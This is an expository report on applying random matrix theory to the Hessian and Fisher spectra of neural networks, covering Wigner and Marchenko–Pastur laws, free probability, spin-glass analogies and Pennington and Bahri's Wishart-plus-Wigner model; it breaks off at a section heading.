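# Random matrix theory applied to the loss landscapes and Hessian spectra of neural networks

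## The Hessian, the Fisher matrix and the tools of random matrix theory

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, or weights. Training changes the parameters step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples. The loss as a function of all the parameters is called the loss landscape or loss surface. The gradient gives its slope at each point, and the Hessian, a square matrix with one row and one column for every parameter, gives its curvature. The Hessian's eigenvalues largely determine how quickly simple training methods can lower the loss, and whether a point where the gradient is zero is a minimum or a saddle.

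Random matrix theory is the study of the eigenvalues of very large matrices with random entries. Physicists developed it for heavy atomic nuclei, which are too complicated to calculate in detail. *Large-Dimensional Random Matrix Theory and Its Applications* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2021) reviews its later use in wireless communications and deep learning. The theory is attractive in each field largely because the distribution of such a matrix's eigenvalues may follow a one-line formula, even though nobody can usefully write down the individual entries.

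Two papers applied random matrix theory to the curvature of networks with one hidden layer. Pennington and Bahri (2017), in *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory*, approximated the eigenvalues of the Hessian at points where the gradient is zero. Pennington and Worah (2018), in *The Spectrum of the Fisher Information Matrix of a Single-Hidden-Layer Neural Network*, found an exact formula for the spectrum of the Fisher matrix, which is closely related to the Hessian. Both calculations assume that the weights and the data are random, an assumption that real networks satisfy at best at the start of training.

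### Curvature and gradient descent

The network's P parameters form a vector θ, and the loss is a function L(θ). The gradient is the vector of first derivatives ∂L/∂θi, and the Hessian H is the P × P matrix of second derivatives ∂²L/∂θi∂θj. Because H is symmetric, it has P real eigenvalues and P mutually perpendicular eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector.

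A critical point is a parameter setting at which the gradient is zero. A small step δ away from such a point θ* changes the loss to

L(θ* + δ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ δᵀHδ,

so the signs of the eigenvalues fix the local shape. If all of them are positive, the point is a minimum. If some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Zero eigenvalues leave the matter open at this order. They often belong to a flat valley floor, where many parameter settings do equally well; Tanner, in *Random DNN training landscape*, a set of Oxford lecture slides, makes this point for losses with no negative curvature. The index α is the fraction of eigenvalues that are negative. In a network with a million parameters, a critical point with α = 0.01 still has 10,000 independent directions leading downhill.

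Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly subtracts η times the gradient from the parameters, where η is the step size. Near a critical point, each step multiplies the displacement along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. If the largest eigenvalue is 100 and η is 0.01, the method reaches the bottom along that eigenvector in one step. Along an eigenvector with λ = 0.01, the factor is 0.9999, and halving the distance takes about 6,900 steps. A larger η would help there, but any η above 2/100 makes the displacement along the steep eigenvector diverge. Gradient descent leaves a saddle because a negative eigenvalue gives a factor above 1. With λ = −1 and the same η of 0.01, the displacement grows by one per cent a step and doubles in about 70 steps. The method works best when the eigenvalues lie close together, because a few large ones limit η and so slow progress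 along the other eigenvectors.

A network with a million parameters is small by current standards, but its Hessian has 10¹² entries. The tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) explains how software can multiply the Hessian by a vector without storing the matrix, using two passes of the same differentiation routine that computes gradients. Computing all the eigenvalues is much harder, which is the practical reason for having a theory. Pennington and Worah put the usual limit for direct calculation at a few tens of thousands of parameters, and they doubt that conclusions from such small models carry over to networks with millions or billions.

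### The two parts of the Hessian

For squared loss the Hessian is a sum of two matrices with very different properties. The smallest network with a hidden layer already has both. It has one input x, one hidden unit and one output, with no nonlinearity:

ŷ = w2·w1·x.

For a single example with target y, let e = ŷ − y be the error and L = ½e² the loss. Differentiating once gives ∂L/∂wi = e·∂ŷ/∂wi. This is a product of two factors that both depend on the weights, so differentiating again gives two terms:

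∂²L/∂wi∂wj = (∂ŷ/∂wi)(∂ŷ/∂wj) + e·∂²ŷ/∂wi∂wj.

With x = 1, w1 = 1, w2 = 2 and y = 1, the output is 2 and the error is 1. The first derivatives of the output are w2x = 2 and w1x = 1, so the first term is a matrix H0 with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1) and eigenvalues 5 and 0. The only nonzero second derivative of the output is the mixed one, which equals x = 1, so the second term is a matrix H1 with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) and eigenvalues +1 and −1. The full Hessian has rows (4, 3) and (3, 1), with eigenvalues of about 5.85 and −0.85. These can't be found by adding the eigenvalues of H0 and H1, because the two matrices have different eigenvectors.

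If the target is changed to 2, the error is zero, so H1 disappears and the Hessian equals H0. One of its eigenvalues is zero because raising w1 slightly and lowering w2 by twice as much leaves the product w2·w1 unchanged to first order. At the origin, where both weights are zero, the gradient vanishes even when y = 1 and the error is −1. H0 is zero there, so the Hessian equals H1. Its eigenvalues are +1 and −1, which makes the origin a saddle of index one half.

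The general case needs only more indices. With m examples and n outputs, Tanner writes the loss as L = (1/2m) Σ e², where the sum runs over every output of every example. The same two differentiations give H = H0 + H1 with

H0 = (1/m) Σ (∂ŷ/∂θa)(∂ŷ/∂θb),

H1 = (1/m) Σ e·∂²ŷ/∂θa∂θb.

H0 is the Gauss–Newton term and H1 the residual term. If J is the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs, with one row per parameter and one column for each output of each example, then H0 = JJᵀ/m. (Some papers use the transpose of this J.) For any vector v,

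vᵀH0v = ‖Jᵀv‖²/m,

which is a squared length and so cannot be negative. Hence H0 has no negative eigenvalues. It has a zero eigenvalue for every independent direction in which no output changes to first order. Since J has mn columns, H0 has at most mn nonzero eigenvalues, and a network with more parameters than that has a guaranteed supply of zeros.

Any negative eigenvalue of the Hessian must therefore come from H1. In a linear network like the one above, the output is linear in each individual weight, so the diagonal of H1 is zero and its eigenvalues sum to zero. Some of them are therefore negative unless all are zero. At fixed parameters, H1 is proportional to the errors, so halving every error halves H1 and leaves H0 unchanged. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) bounds the difference between the Hessian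 and the Gauss–Newton term by a quantity that shrinks with the errors, and the two are equal when the model fits its data perfectly.

A nonzero H1 requires both nonzero errors and outputs that are curved functions of the parameters. The KFAC tutorial illustrates both conditions with a version of the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem for optimisation methods. This version, (1 − x1)² + 10(x2 − x1²)², is a weighted sum of two squared errors. The first error is linear in the parameters, so it adds nothing to H1, whatever its size. The second is curved, and it makes the Hessian differ from the Gauss–Newton term in a single entry, by 40(x1² − x2). This difference is zero exactly where the second error is zero. The tutorial also gives a second definition of H0, as the Hessian obtained when the network is replaced by its linear approximation at the current parameters and the loss function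 is left unchanged.

### The Fisher information matrix

H0 has a second meaning, from statistics. Up to a constant, the squared loss ½(ŷ − y)² is the negative logarithm of the probability of y under a Gaussian distribution with mean ŷ and variance 1. Minimising squared loss is then the same as fitting a probabilistic model that places a bell curve of fixed width around each of the network's outputs. The Fisher information matrix F measures how strongly these distributions respond to the parameters. Its definition uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a small parameter change δ, F is the matrix in

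KL(model at θ, model at θ + δ) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ.

The divergence between two Gaussians of unit variance is half the squared distance between their means. A change δ in the parameters moves the means by Jᵀδ to first order, so the divergence averaged over the m examples is ‖Jᵀδ‖²/2m. Comparing this with the definition gives F = JJᵀ/m = H0. For squared loss, the Fisher matrix therefore equals the Gauss–Newton term at every parameter setting. In the two-weight network, F has rows (4, 2) and (2, 1) whether the target is 1 or 2.

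The same result follows from the Hessian, because F is also the average Hessian one would get by replacing the true targets with ones drawn from the model's own distribution. Those targets scatter evenly around the outputs, so the errors average to zero and H1 drops out, leaving H0. Kunstner and colleagues trace the equality between F and H0 for regression to a 2000 paper by Heskes. They also report later extensions to classification with cross-entropy loss, where H0 has an extra factor for the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs.

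The term "empirical Fisher" has two meanings in this literature. In much of machine learning it means the average outer product of the loss gradients, computed with the true targets. This matrix differs from the Fisher matrix: in the two-weight network it equals e² times H0, so it vanishes at a perfect fit, where the Fisher matrix still has the eigenvalue 5. Authors closer to statistics use the term for what this report calls the Fisher matrix, which averages over a finite sample of inputs instead of the full input distribution. Kunstner and colleagues found published work that treated the two matrices as interchangeable, and they warn that studies of network curvature based on the gradient version may have reached wrong conclusions.

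### Two laws for random matrices

The spectrum, or spectral density, of an N × N symmetric matrix with eigenvalues λ1, …, λN is

ρ(λ) = (1/N) Σ δ(λ − λj),

where δ is a spike of unit area. In practice one draws a histogram. The index α is the area under ρ to the left of zero. For two kinds of random matrix, the histogram approaches a fixed curve as N grows.

A Wigner matrix is symmetric, and its entries on and above the diagonal are independent random numbers with mean zero and a common variance. If that variance is σ²/N, the spectrum tends to the semicircle law:

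ρ(λ) = √(4σ² − λ²) / (2πσ²) for λ between −2σ and 2σ, and zero elsewhere.

The division by N keeps the eigenvalues at a fixed scale. Without it, their spread would grow in proportion to √N. The eigenvalues have standard deviation σ, and half of them are negative.

A Wishart matrix has the form JJᵀ, where J is an N × p matrix of independent random entries with mean zero. It is the standard model of a sample covariance matrix, with N measured quantities and p samples. Let φ = N/p, and let the entries of J have variance σ/p. As N and p grow together at fixed φ, the spectrum tends to the Marchenko–Pastur law:

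ρ(λ) = √((λ − λ₋)(λ₊ − λ)) / (2πσφλ) for λ between λ₋ and λ₊,

with edges λ± = σ(1 ± √φ)². If φ is greater than 1, a fraction 1 − 1/φ of the eigenvalues is exactly zero, and the formula describes the rest.

For φ = 1/4 and σ = 1 the edges are 0.25 and 2.25. Suppose a statistician measures uncorrelated quantities, each with variance 1, so that every eigenvalue of the true covariance matrix is 1. With four samples per quantity, sampling noise alone spreads the estimated eigenvalues between these edges. The range narrows with more samples, and all the eigenvalues approach 1 as φ goes to zero. At φ = 1 the edges are 0 and 4, and at φ = 2 half of the eigenvalues are zero. In the application to networks, the parameters take the place of the measured quantities and the outputs of all examples take the place of the samples, so φ is the capacity ratio, the number of parameters divided by the number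 of effective examples.

Pennington and Bahri, and Tanner's slides, which follow them, give the entries of J a variance of σ²/p, which would make the average eigenvalue σ². But their formula for the Marchenko–Pastur law has edges at σ(1 ± √φ)², which makes the average σ. The two agree only when σ = 1. This report follows the convention in that formula, so σ is the standard deviation of the eigenvalues in the semicircle law and their mean in the Marchenko–Pastur law.

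### Why a sum is difficult

Pennington and Bahri's first model replaces H0 with a Wishart matrix, which also has no negative eigenvalues, and H1 with a Wigner matrix, which also has eigenvalues of both signs. The model then requires the spectrum of their sum, which the two separate spectra do not determine.

Suppose A and B each have half of their eigenvalues at +1 and half at −1. If they share eigenvectors, the spectrum of A + B depends on how the signs pair up. Matching signs give eigenvalues +2 and −2, opposite signs give the zero matrix, and random pairing gives −2, 0 and +2 in the proportions 1 : 2 : 1. Free independence corresponds only to a fourth case, in which a random rotation sets the eigenvectors of B independently of A. The eigenvalues of the sum then have the smooth density 1/(π√(4 − λ²)) between −2 and 2, which is lowest in the middle and steepest at the ends.

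Speicher, in *Free Probability Theory and Random Matrices*, gives the exact definition, which Dan Voiculescu introduced in 1985. Write τ(M) for the average eigenvalue of M in the limit of large N. To centre a matrix means to subtract the multiple of the identity that makes τ zero. A and B are freely independent if τ vanishes for every alternating product of centred powers:

τ[(A^j − τ(A^j))·(B^k − τ(B^k))·(A^l − τ(A^l))·…] = 0 for all exponents j, k, l, ….

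The definition amounts to a rule for computing the average of any mixed product from the averages of powers of A and of B alone. The shortest case gives τ(AB) = τ(A)τ(B), just as for ordinary independent random numbers. The next one already differs:

τ(ABAB) = τ(A²)τ(B)² + τ(A)²τ(B²) − τ(A)²τ(B)².

Ordinary numbers commute, so for them the answer would be τ(A²)τ(B²). In the example with eigenvalues ±1, the free rule gives 0 and the ordinary rule gives 1. As a result, the average fourth power of the eigenvalues is 6 for the smooth curve and 8 for the three spikes.

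The definition of free independence is hard to check directly, but a theorem that Voiculescu proved in 1991 gives sufficient conditions for it. Two large random matrices are freely independent in the limit if each has a limiting spectrum, if the entries of one are independent of the entries of the other, and if at least one of them is equally likely to appear in any rotated form. A Gaussian Wigner matrix meets the last condition. One of Speicher's first examples adds a Gaussian matrix to an independent Wishart matrix with φ = 1/2, simulated at N = 3,000. Pennington and Bahri use the same two types of matrix. In an actual network, H0 and H1 do not meet the theorem's conditions because both are functions of the same weights and inputs, so their free independence has to be assumed.

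### Computing the spectrum of a sum

The calculation uses two transforms. The Stieltjes transform of a spectrum ρ is

G(z) = ∫ ρ(t)/(z − t) dt,

for complex numbers z away from the eigenvalues. For a matrix M it equals the average diagonal entry of (z − M)⁻¹, a quantity that is often easier to calculate than the eigenvalues. The spectrum comes back through the inversion formula

ρ(λ) = −(1/π) · lim Im G(λ + iε), as ε falls to zero from above.

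This works because the imaginary part of 1/(λ + iε − t) is, apart from its sign, a narrow peak of width ε around t = λ. For ε > 0 the formula gives a blurred histogram, and the blur disappears as ε → 0. Some authors, including Ge and colleagues, define the transform with the opposite sign, so formulas from different papers can't always be combined without changing a sign.

The R-transform is the same information in another form. Take the equation g = G(z), solve it for z, and subtract 1/g. What remains is R(g), so that

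R(G(z)) + 1/G(z) = z.

If all eigenvalues equal a constant c, then G(z) = 1/(z − c), so z = c + 1/g and R = c. In general, the expansion of R in powers of g starts with the mean of the eigenvalues plus their variance times g, and the later terms describe finer features of their distribution.

| Law | Random matrix | Edges | Mean | Variance | R(g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semicircle | Wigner, entries of variance σ²/N | ±2σ | 0 | σ² | σ²g |
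| Marchenko–Pastur | Wishart JJᵀ, entries of J of variance σ/p | σ(1 ± √φ)² | σ | σ²φ | σ/(1 − σφg) |

The point of the R-transform is that it adds. If A and B are freely independent, the R-transform of A + B is the R-transform of A plus that of B. This gives a recipe in four steps:

1. Compute the Stieltjes transform of each spectrum.
2. Solve each for z and subtract 1/g, which gives the two R-transforms.
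3. Add them, and solve R(G) + 1/G = z for the Stieltjes transform of the sum. There are usually several solutions; the right one behaves like 1/z when z is very large.
4. Recover the density with the inversion formula.

Two semicircles make a good test because the spectrum of the sum can also be found directly. If the first matrix has σ = 3 and the second has σ = 4, their R-transforms are 9g and 16g, which add to 25g, the R-transform of a semicircle with σ = 5. The equation in step 3 is then 25G + 1/G = z, a quadratic whose correct solution is G = (z − √(z² − 100))/50. Between −10 and 10 the square root is imaginary, and step 4 gives the density √(100 − λ²)/(50π), which is the semicircle law for σ = 5. The direct calculation gives the same answer, since adding two independent Wigner matrices entry by entry gives another Wigner matrix, with entries of variance (9 + 16)/N. Because it is the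 variances that add, the separate edges at 6 and 8 combine to give an edge at 10 rather than 14.

The recipe also works for the matrices with eigenvalues ±1. Each has G(z) = z/(z² − 1), and their sum has G(z) = 1/√(z² − 4), whose inversion gives the smooth curve described above.

### What "limiting" and "universal" mean

All of these laws describe the limit of infinite matrix size. They hold for a typical single matrix, not just for an average over many, so the eigenvalue histogram of one sufficiently large Wigner matrix is close to the semicircle. Averaging over many samples makes the curve visible at smaller N, which is why Speicher uses averages for matrices of moderate size.

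A limiting density also describes only fractions of the eigenvalues, so it gives no information about any fixed number of them. Ten eigenvalues far from the rest, in a matrix with a million rows, contribute nothing to the curve, although a single one can determine the step size of gradient descent. The continuous mass of eigenvalues is called the bulk, and the eigenvalues separated from it are called outliers. Pure Wigner and Wishart matrices with reasonably well-behaved entries have no outliers, and their extreme eigenvalues converge to the edges of the law, but a little added structure can produce outliers. Ge and colleagues give the rule for a sample covariance matrix when one of the true eigenvalues is a > 1 and all others are 1. If a exceeds 1 + √φ, one sample eigenvalue leaves the bulk and settles at a + φa/(a − 1). For φ = 1/4 the threshold is 1.5, so a true eigenvalue of 3 produces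 an outlier at 3.375, well above the edge at 2.25, while a true eigenvalue of 1.4 produces none.

The matrix size at which the limit becomes a good approximation depends on the matrix and on the part of the spectrum. Pennington and Worah compared their limiting formula with simulated networks of width 16, 32, 64 and 128. Convergence was so slow near the small eigenvalues that they caution against judging large networks by simulations of small ones. At width 128 their network has 32,768 parameters, which is already close to the size at which direct calculation becomes impractical.

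Universality means that the limiting spectrum does not depend on the distribution of the individual entries. The semicircle appears whether the entries are Gaussian or take the values +1/√N and −1/√N with equal probability, and the Marchenko–Pastur law does not require Gaussian entries either. Theorists can therefore calculate with Gaussian matrices and hope that the results also describe non-Gaussian ones.

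Universality also appears at a finer scale, in local spacing statistics, which describe the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues after rescaling to remove the overall density. In large random symmetric matrices, these gaps follow a common pattern in which very small gaps are rare. Baskerville (2023), in *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks*, reports this pattern in real networks. The pattern also occurs in many matrices whose overall density looks nothing like a semicircle, so finding it in a Hessian is not evidence for the semicircle or any other global curve.

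Both kinds of universality still require assumptions about how the entries depend on one another. The basic theorems require independent entries. Weak correlations still give a semicircle, but stronger ones lead to other curves. The entries of a network's Hessian are all computed from the same weights and examples, so they can't be assumed to be independent.

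## Predictions borrowed from random landscapes and spin glasses

The earliest predictions about the Hessians of neural networks came from physicists' earlier work on certain random functions, which had established where the critical points lie and how the functions curve around them. In 2014 and 2015, two groups argued that the loss of a large network resembles such a function, the first by analogy and the second through an approximate derivation.

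### Critical points of a Gaussian random function

Bray and Dean (2006), in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, counted the critical points of a random function φ of N variables. Its values at any set of points are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. The covariance between its values at x and y is N·f(|x − y|²/2N), where f is a smooth function that determines how quickly φ varies. They call φ/N the energy, ε, which is the analogue of a network's loss, although it can be negative.

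The count uses the Kac–Rice formula, which *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (Pacco, 2025) traces to a 1943 calculation of the average number of real roots of a random polynomial. The number of zeros of a one-variable function g is ∫ δ(g(x))·|g′(x)| dx. The delta function alone would contribute 1/|g′| at each zero, so multiplying by |g′| makes each zero count as one. For critical points, the gradient replaces g and the absolute value of the Hessian's determinant replaces |g′|. Restricting the integral to one energy and one index gives the number of critical points with that energy and index.

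The covariances of the second derivatives follow from f. They are those of the matrix

H = W + s·I,

where W is a Wigner matrix whose off-diagonal entries have variance f″(0)/N, I is the identity, and s is a single Gaussian number with the same variance. Adding s·I moves every eigenvalue by s, so the spectrum is a semicircle with half-width 2√f″(0), centred at s instead of zero. The number s is correlated with the energy, and the correlation is negative: where φ is low, the semicircle tends to lie further to the right.

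Since s has a standard deviation of order 1/√N, a shift of order one is exponentially unlikely at any given point. But a large region contains exponentially many critical points, so many of them have such shifts. Without the common term, the index of a Wigner matrix could change only if its semicircle were distorted, which has probability of order e^(−cN²), far too small for the number of critical points to offset.

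For f(x) = e^(−x), the semicircle runs from −ε − 2 to −ε + 2. The index, or fraction of negative eigenvalues, is 1/2 at ε = 0, about 0.20 at ε = −1, and zero at ε = −2. Typical critical points are minima below ε = −2 and maxima above ε = +2. Just above the lower threshold, the index grows as the 3/2 power of the distance from it, the same exponent as in Pennington and Bahri's model. For other choices of f, most minima lie somewhat above the corresponding lower threshold, at energies where saddles still outnumber them.

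### The saddle-point picture of training

In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) proposed that neural networks follow the same pattern. On this view, training slows near saddles and their surrounding plateaus, which can look like poor local minima. They also concluded that nearly all true local minima have an error close to that of the global minimum.

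Bray and Dean's formulas alone do not support that conclusion. In their model, the global minimum gets deeper as the search region grows, but the energy of a typical minimum stays the same, so the gap between the two can be considerable. This gap does not affect the relation between energy and index, which is the part Dauphin and colleagues tested.

They trained small networks on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10), both reduced to 10 × 10 pixels, so that they could compute the whole Hessian. To find critical points they used Newton's method, which divides the gradient along each eigenvector by the eigenvalue. Near a critical point this step lands on the point whether the eigenvalue is positive or negative, so the method finds saddles as readily as minima. For MNIST they ran 200 searches. Half started from points along earlier training runs, with a little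 noise added, and half from random weights. For CIFAR-10 they started from 100 networks at various stages of training.

In both cases the critical points clustered along a curve on which the index rose with the error, and the spectrum shifted left as the error rose. But the spectrum also had a large peak at zero, which a shifted semicircle would not have and which Dauphin and colleagues interpreted as a sign of plateaus. The experiment therefore supports the qualitative relation between index and error, but not the random function that suggested it. That support also depends on whether the searches reached true critical points, which later tests called into question.

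They also had indirect evidence from larger networks. Their "saddle-free" variant of Newton's method divides each gradient component by the absolute value of the corresponding Hessian eigenvalue, so it moves away from saddles instead of towards them. On a network with seven hidden layers, ordinary training stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0. Switching to the new method reduced the error to 0.57, below the previous best of 0.69. In a small recurrent network that had also stalled, the new method helped, while a damped Newton method made little difference. This suggests that negative curvature was part of the obstacle, at least in that network.

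### From a ReLU network to a spin glass

Dauphin and colleagues did not explain why a network's loss should resemble a Gaussian random function. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015) tried to explain this by relating the loss to the spherical spin glass. This is a physicists' model of a magnet with irregularly aligned spins, represented by real numbers whose squares have a fixed sum.

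They considered a network with H layers of weights, one output and ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes on its weighted input if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The output is therefore a sum over all paths from an input to the output:

Y = q · Σ (input at the start of the path) × A × w(1)·w(2)···w(H),

where q is a constant, the w's are the weights along the path, and A is 1 if every unit on the path is active and 0 if not. This formula is exact. Several assumptions then turn it into a spin glass:

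1. Every path has its own input, an independent Gaussian number (independence).
2. Every path is active with the same probability, independently of the inputs.
3. A network with far fewer distinct weights would classify almost equally well (redundancy). Choromanska and colleagues cite work in which up to 95% of a network's parameters were redundant.
4. The distinct weights are spread evenly over the connections, so that every ordered product of H of them occurs about equally often (uniformity).
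5. The squares of the weights have a fixed sum.

They also simplify the loss. They use the absolute loss or the hinge loss, both of which consist of straight pieces, and treat the choice of piece as random. The loss then becomes linear in the output and, apart from constants, equals

L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) · Σ X(i1, …, iH) · w(i1)···w(iH), with w(1)² + … + w(Λ)² = Λ.

The sum runs over all choices of H indices from 1 to Λ, the X's are independent standard Gaussian numbers, and Λ is the H-th root of the number of paths.

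An example shows the size of these steps. A network with 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units has 7,550 weights and 250,000 paths, so H = 3 and Λ ≈ 63. The spin glass that replaces it has 63 weights instead of 7,550, and about 250,000 independent random coefficients instead of 100 input values per example.

Once the loss has this form, the theorems that Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý proved for spin glasses apply. At a critical point where L = Λu, the Hessian is again a Wigner matrix plus a multiple of the identity. Its semicircle is centred at −Hu and has half-width 2√(H(H−1)), so its left edge reaches zero at u = −E∞, where

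E∞ = 2√((H − 1)/H).

Above this level, almost every critical point is a saddle with many downhill directions. All critical points with a fixed number of negative eigenvalues lie in a band between −E∞ and the global minimum at −E0. For H = 3, the formulas put the band between −1.657 and −1.633, a width of about 1.5% of its depth. The band contains only minima up to about −1.653. Above that, saddles with one downhill direction also appear, then saddles with two, and so on. Minima outnumber the saddles throughout the band by a factor that grows exponentially with Λ.

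Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that training ends in this band, where all minima are about equally good. Reaching the global minimum would take exponentially long because the barriers grow in proportion to Λ. They argued that finding it would often lead to overfitting anyway.

For comparison, they trained 1,000 networks at each of five sizes, with 25 to 500 units in one hidden layer, and ran similar simulations of the spin glass. The final losses varied less from run to run as either system grew. At 25 hidden units, the index at the end of training was at most about 0.01. These results fit the predicted band, but many other theories would also predict less variation in larger networks. The published comparison also used test losses, which the theory does not describe, and rescaled them by a curve fitted to the networks' results.

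### Objections to the mapping

Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015), three members of the same group, made the strongest early criticism. In *Open Problem*, they called the assumptions "possibly unrealistic" and asked whether some could be dropped. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, singled out two. The first is that every path has independent inputs, which means no two paths share an input, although in a real network each input feeds thousands of paths. The second is that a path's activity is independent of the data, which means the units no longer respond to the network's input and defeats most of the purpose of a nonlinearity.

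The predicted spectrum is wrong as well. *A spin glass model for the loss surfaces of generative adversarial networks* (2021) notes that the mapping implies a semicircular spectrum, which Hessians measured in real networks do not have. It still models a pair of networks trained against each other as two interacting spin glasses. Much of the later work in this line likewise treats spin glasses as a convenient setting for studying optimisation, without claiming to derive them from a network.

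In *Comparing Dynamics*, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018) tested the analogy throughout training. They followed four networks, from one with a single hidden layer of 10,000 units to an 18-layer image classifier, and compared them with a spin glass with H = 3 after sudden cooling. Besides the loss, they measured how far the weights moved between a time t_w and a later time t_w + t. In a glass, this distance depends on t_w because the system moves more slowly the longer it has run, which physicists call aging.

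The networks also aged while their loss was falling, and they showed no sign of having to cross barriers. When their loss approached zero, though, the aging stopped and the weights moved around at the bottom of the landscape. The 18-layer network did not run long enough to show this last stage clearly. The glass, by contrast, keeps aging and stays stuck near the top of the band, well above its global minimum.

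Aging by itself is poor evidence for a rugged landscape, since it also appeared in a network with 10,000 hidden units, which closely resembles a model proved to have no barriers when it is wide enough. Baity-Jesi and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a growing number of flat directions. When they cut that network to 10 hidden units, its loss levelled off above zero and its weights moved much as the spins in a glass do. The resemblance was therefore closest in a network too small to fit its data, which is awkward for the mapping because it holds in the limit of large networks.

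### Other activation functions

In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2021), Baskerville, Keating and colleagues defended the mapping's assumptions of Gaussian data and independence as reasonable simplifications for a first theory. But they thought a result that held only for ReLU units would be suspicious, because networks with other activation functions also train well.

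They approximated a general activation function by a finite number of straight pieces and kept the other assumptions, again treating the choice of piece at each unit as random. The constant terms of the pieces add a nonrandom function of the weights to the spin glass. In the Hessian, this contributes a matrix with only two nonzero eigenvalues, which cannot alter the bulk of the spectrum. The number of critical points therefore grows at the same exponential rate as before, and the activation function affects only a factor in front of the exponential. The thresholds E0, E1, …, E∞ are also unchanged, but the layers become slightly less sharp because the bound on the number of downhill directions in each layer rises by two.

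Baskerville and colleagues conclude from this that the original result was not specific to the ReLU, but that a theory in which the activation function has little effect misses something that matters a good deal in practice.

They also checked the assumption of random activity, under which every unit would be active on roughly the same share of the inputs. The shares were similar in an untrained, fully connected ReLU network with Gaussian inputs, but they varied widely in the other ReLU cases, including the networks trained on digits. The assumption is thus most plausible before training, but it is meant to explain the minima that matter at the end of training.

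### The missing Gauss–Newton term

The mapping also discards the structure of the Hessian. A loss that is linear in the output has no curvature with respect to the output, so H0, the only part of a squared-loss Hessian left at a perfect fit, is zero. The spin-glass Hessian therefore contains only second derivatives of the output. The spin-glass energy also does not include the number of training examples, so the model is the same whether a network has too few parameters to fit its data or more than enough. This difference was decisive in the experiments of Baity-Jesi and colleagues.

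Pennington and Bahri kept the squared loss and both parts of the Hessian, H0 and H1. In a Gaussian landscape or a spin glass, higher energy shifts the Hessian's semicircular spectrum to the left without changing its shape. In their model, higher energy changes the shape of the spectrum because it enlarges H1 relative to H0. The spectrum also depends on the ratio of parameters to examples.

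## Pennington and Bahri's first model of the Hessian

Pennington and Bahri's Wishart-plus-Wigner model has only two parameters, the energy ε and the capacity ratio φ. Together they determine the whole spectrum at a critical point, and therefore the index.

Sums of this kind had already appeared in string theory. *The Wasteland of Random Supergravities* (2011) approximates the Hessian of a random physical energy by the sum of one Wigner matrix and two Wishart matrices, and also treats all three matrices as freely independent. Pennington and Bahri related such a sum to a network's loss and number of training examples.

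### The network and the limit

The network has n inputs, n hidden units and n outputs. It has no biases, which are constants that many networks add to the input of each unit. Its parameters are the entries of two n × n weight matrices, so there are 2n² of them. Each of the m examples supplies n errors, which makes mn effective examples and a capacity ratio of

φ = 2n²/(mn) = 2n/m.

The loss is L = (1/2m) Σ e², summed over all errors, and the energy is ε = L/n, which is half the mean squared error per output. If the targets have variance 1, a network that always outputs zero has an energy of 1/2, which gives a scale for the numbers below.

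In the limit, n and m grow together while φ stays fixed. A network with n = 100 and m = 400 has 20,000 parameters, 40,000 effective examples and φ = 1/2. Doubling both n and m quadruples the number of parameters but leaves φ unchanged. In classical statistics, m usually grows while n stays fixed, so φ goes to zero.

### The assumptions

Pennington and Bahri make four primary assumptions:

1. H0 and H1 are freely independent.
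2. The errors are independent normal random numbers with mean zero and variance 2ε.
3. The data are independent normal random numbers.
4. The weights are independent normal random numbers.

The fourth assumption is most plausible before training, because programs commonly initialise the weights this way. Training then makes the weights depend on the data and on one another, so the assumption is harder to defend at critical points, where training is supposed to end. Transforming the inputs so that different features are uncorrelated and have equal variance brings them closer to the third assumption, though images keep a good deal of structure even then. Universality makes it plausible that neither the data nor the weights need to be exactly normal, but it does not remove the need for independence.

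The second assumption sets the size of the errors without adding a parameter, because ε is defined as half their mean square. The assumption is mainly meant to represent the condition that the gradient is zero.

The first assumption is the hardest to justify by argument, because H0 and H1 share their weights and inputs. It may still be reasonable, because the errors appear in H1 but not in H0, which gives H1 its own source of randomness. Pennington and Bahri supported the assumption mainly with a numerical check on a small trained network.

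The model's prediction for the index depends on the assumption of free independence, under which the positive curvature of H0 can cancel all the negative curvature of H1. In *The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training*, Jacot and colleagues (2019) found that the two parts instead become orthogonal in their setting, meaning that their product tends to zero. The nonzero eigenvalues of the sum are then those of H0 together with those of H1. Every negative eigenvalue of H1 survives, however small the errors are, so the index does not fall to zero at any positive energy.

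To get explicit formulas, Pennington and Bahri also assume that the entries of the Jacobian J, the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs, are independent and normal, and that so are the entries of H1 on and above the diagonal. H0 = JJᵀ/m is then a Wishart matrix, and H1 is a Wigner matrix.

The secondary assumption does not follow from the primary ones, and it is false for an actual network. Each output depends on only n of the n² weights in the second layer, so for n = 100, 99% of the entries of J that belong to those weights are zero. The network's H1 also has far less randomness than a Wigner matrix. A Wigner matrix with 20,000 rows has about 200 million independent entries, while H1 is a function of 40,000 errors, 40,000 input values and 20,000 weights. Ge and colleagues call the assumptions quite mild for a random network, which is easier to accept for the primary assumptions than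 for the secondary one. The practical justification for the secondary assumption is that a spectrum often depends on only a few overall properties of a matrix, and that the refined model for ReLU networks replaces the Wigner matrix with something closer to the real H1.

### Random errors in place of a zero gradient

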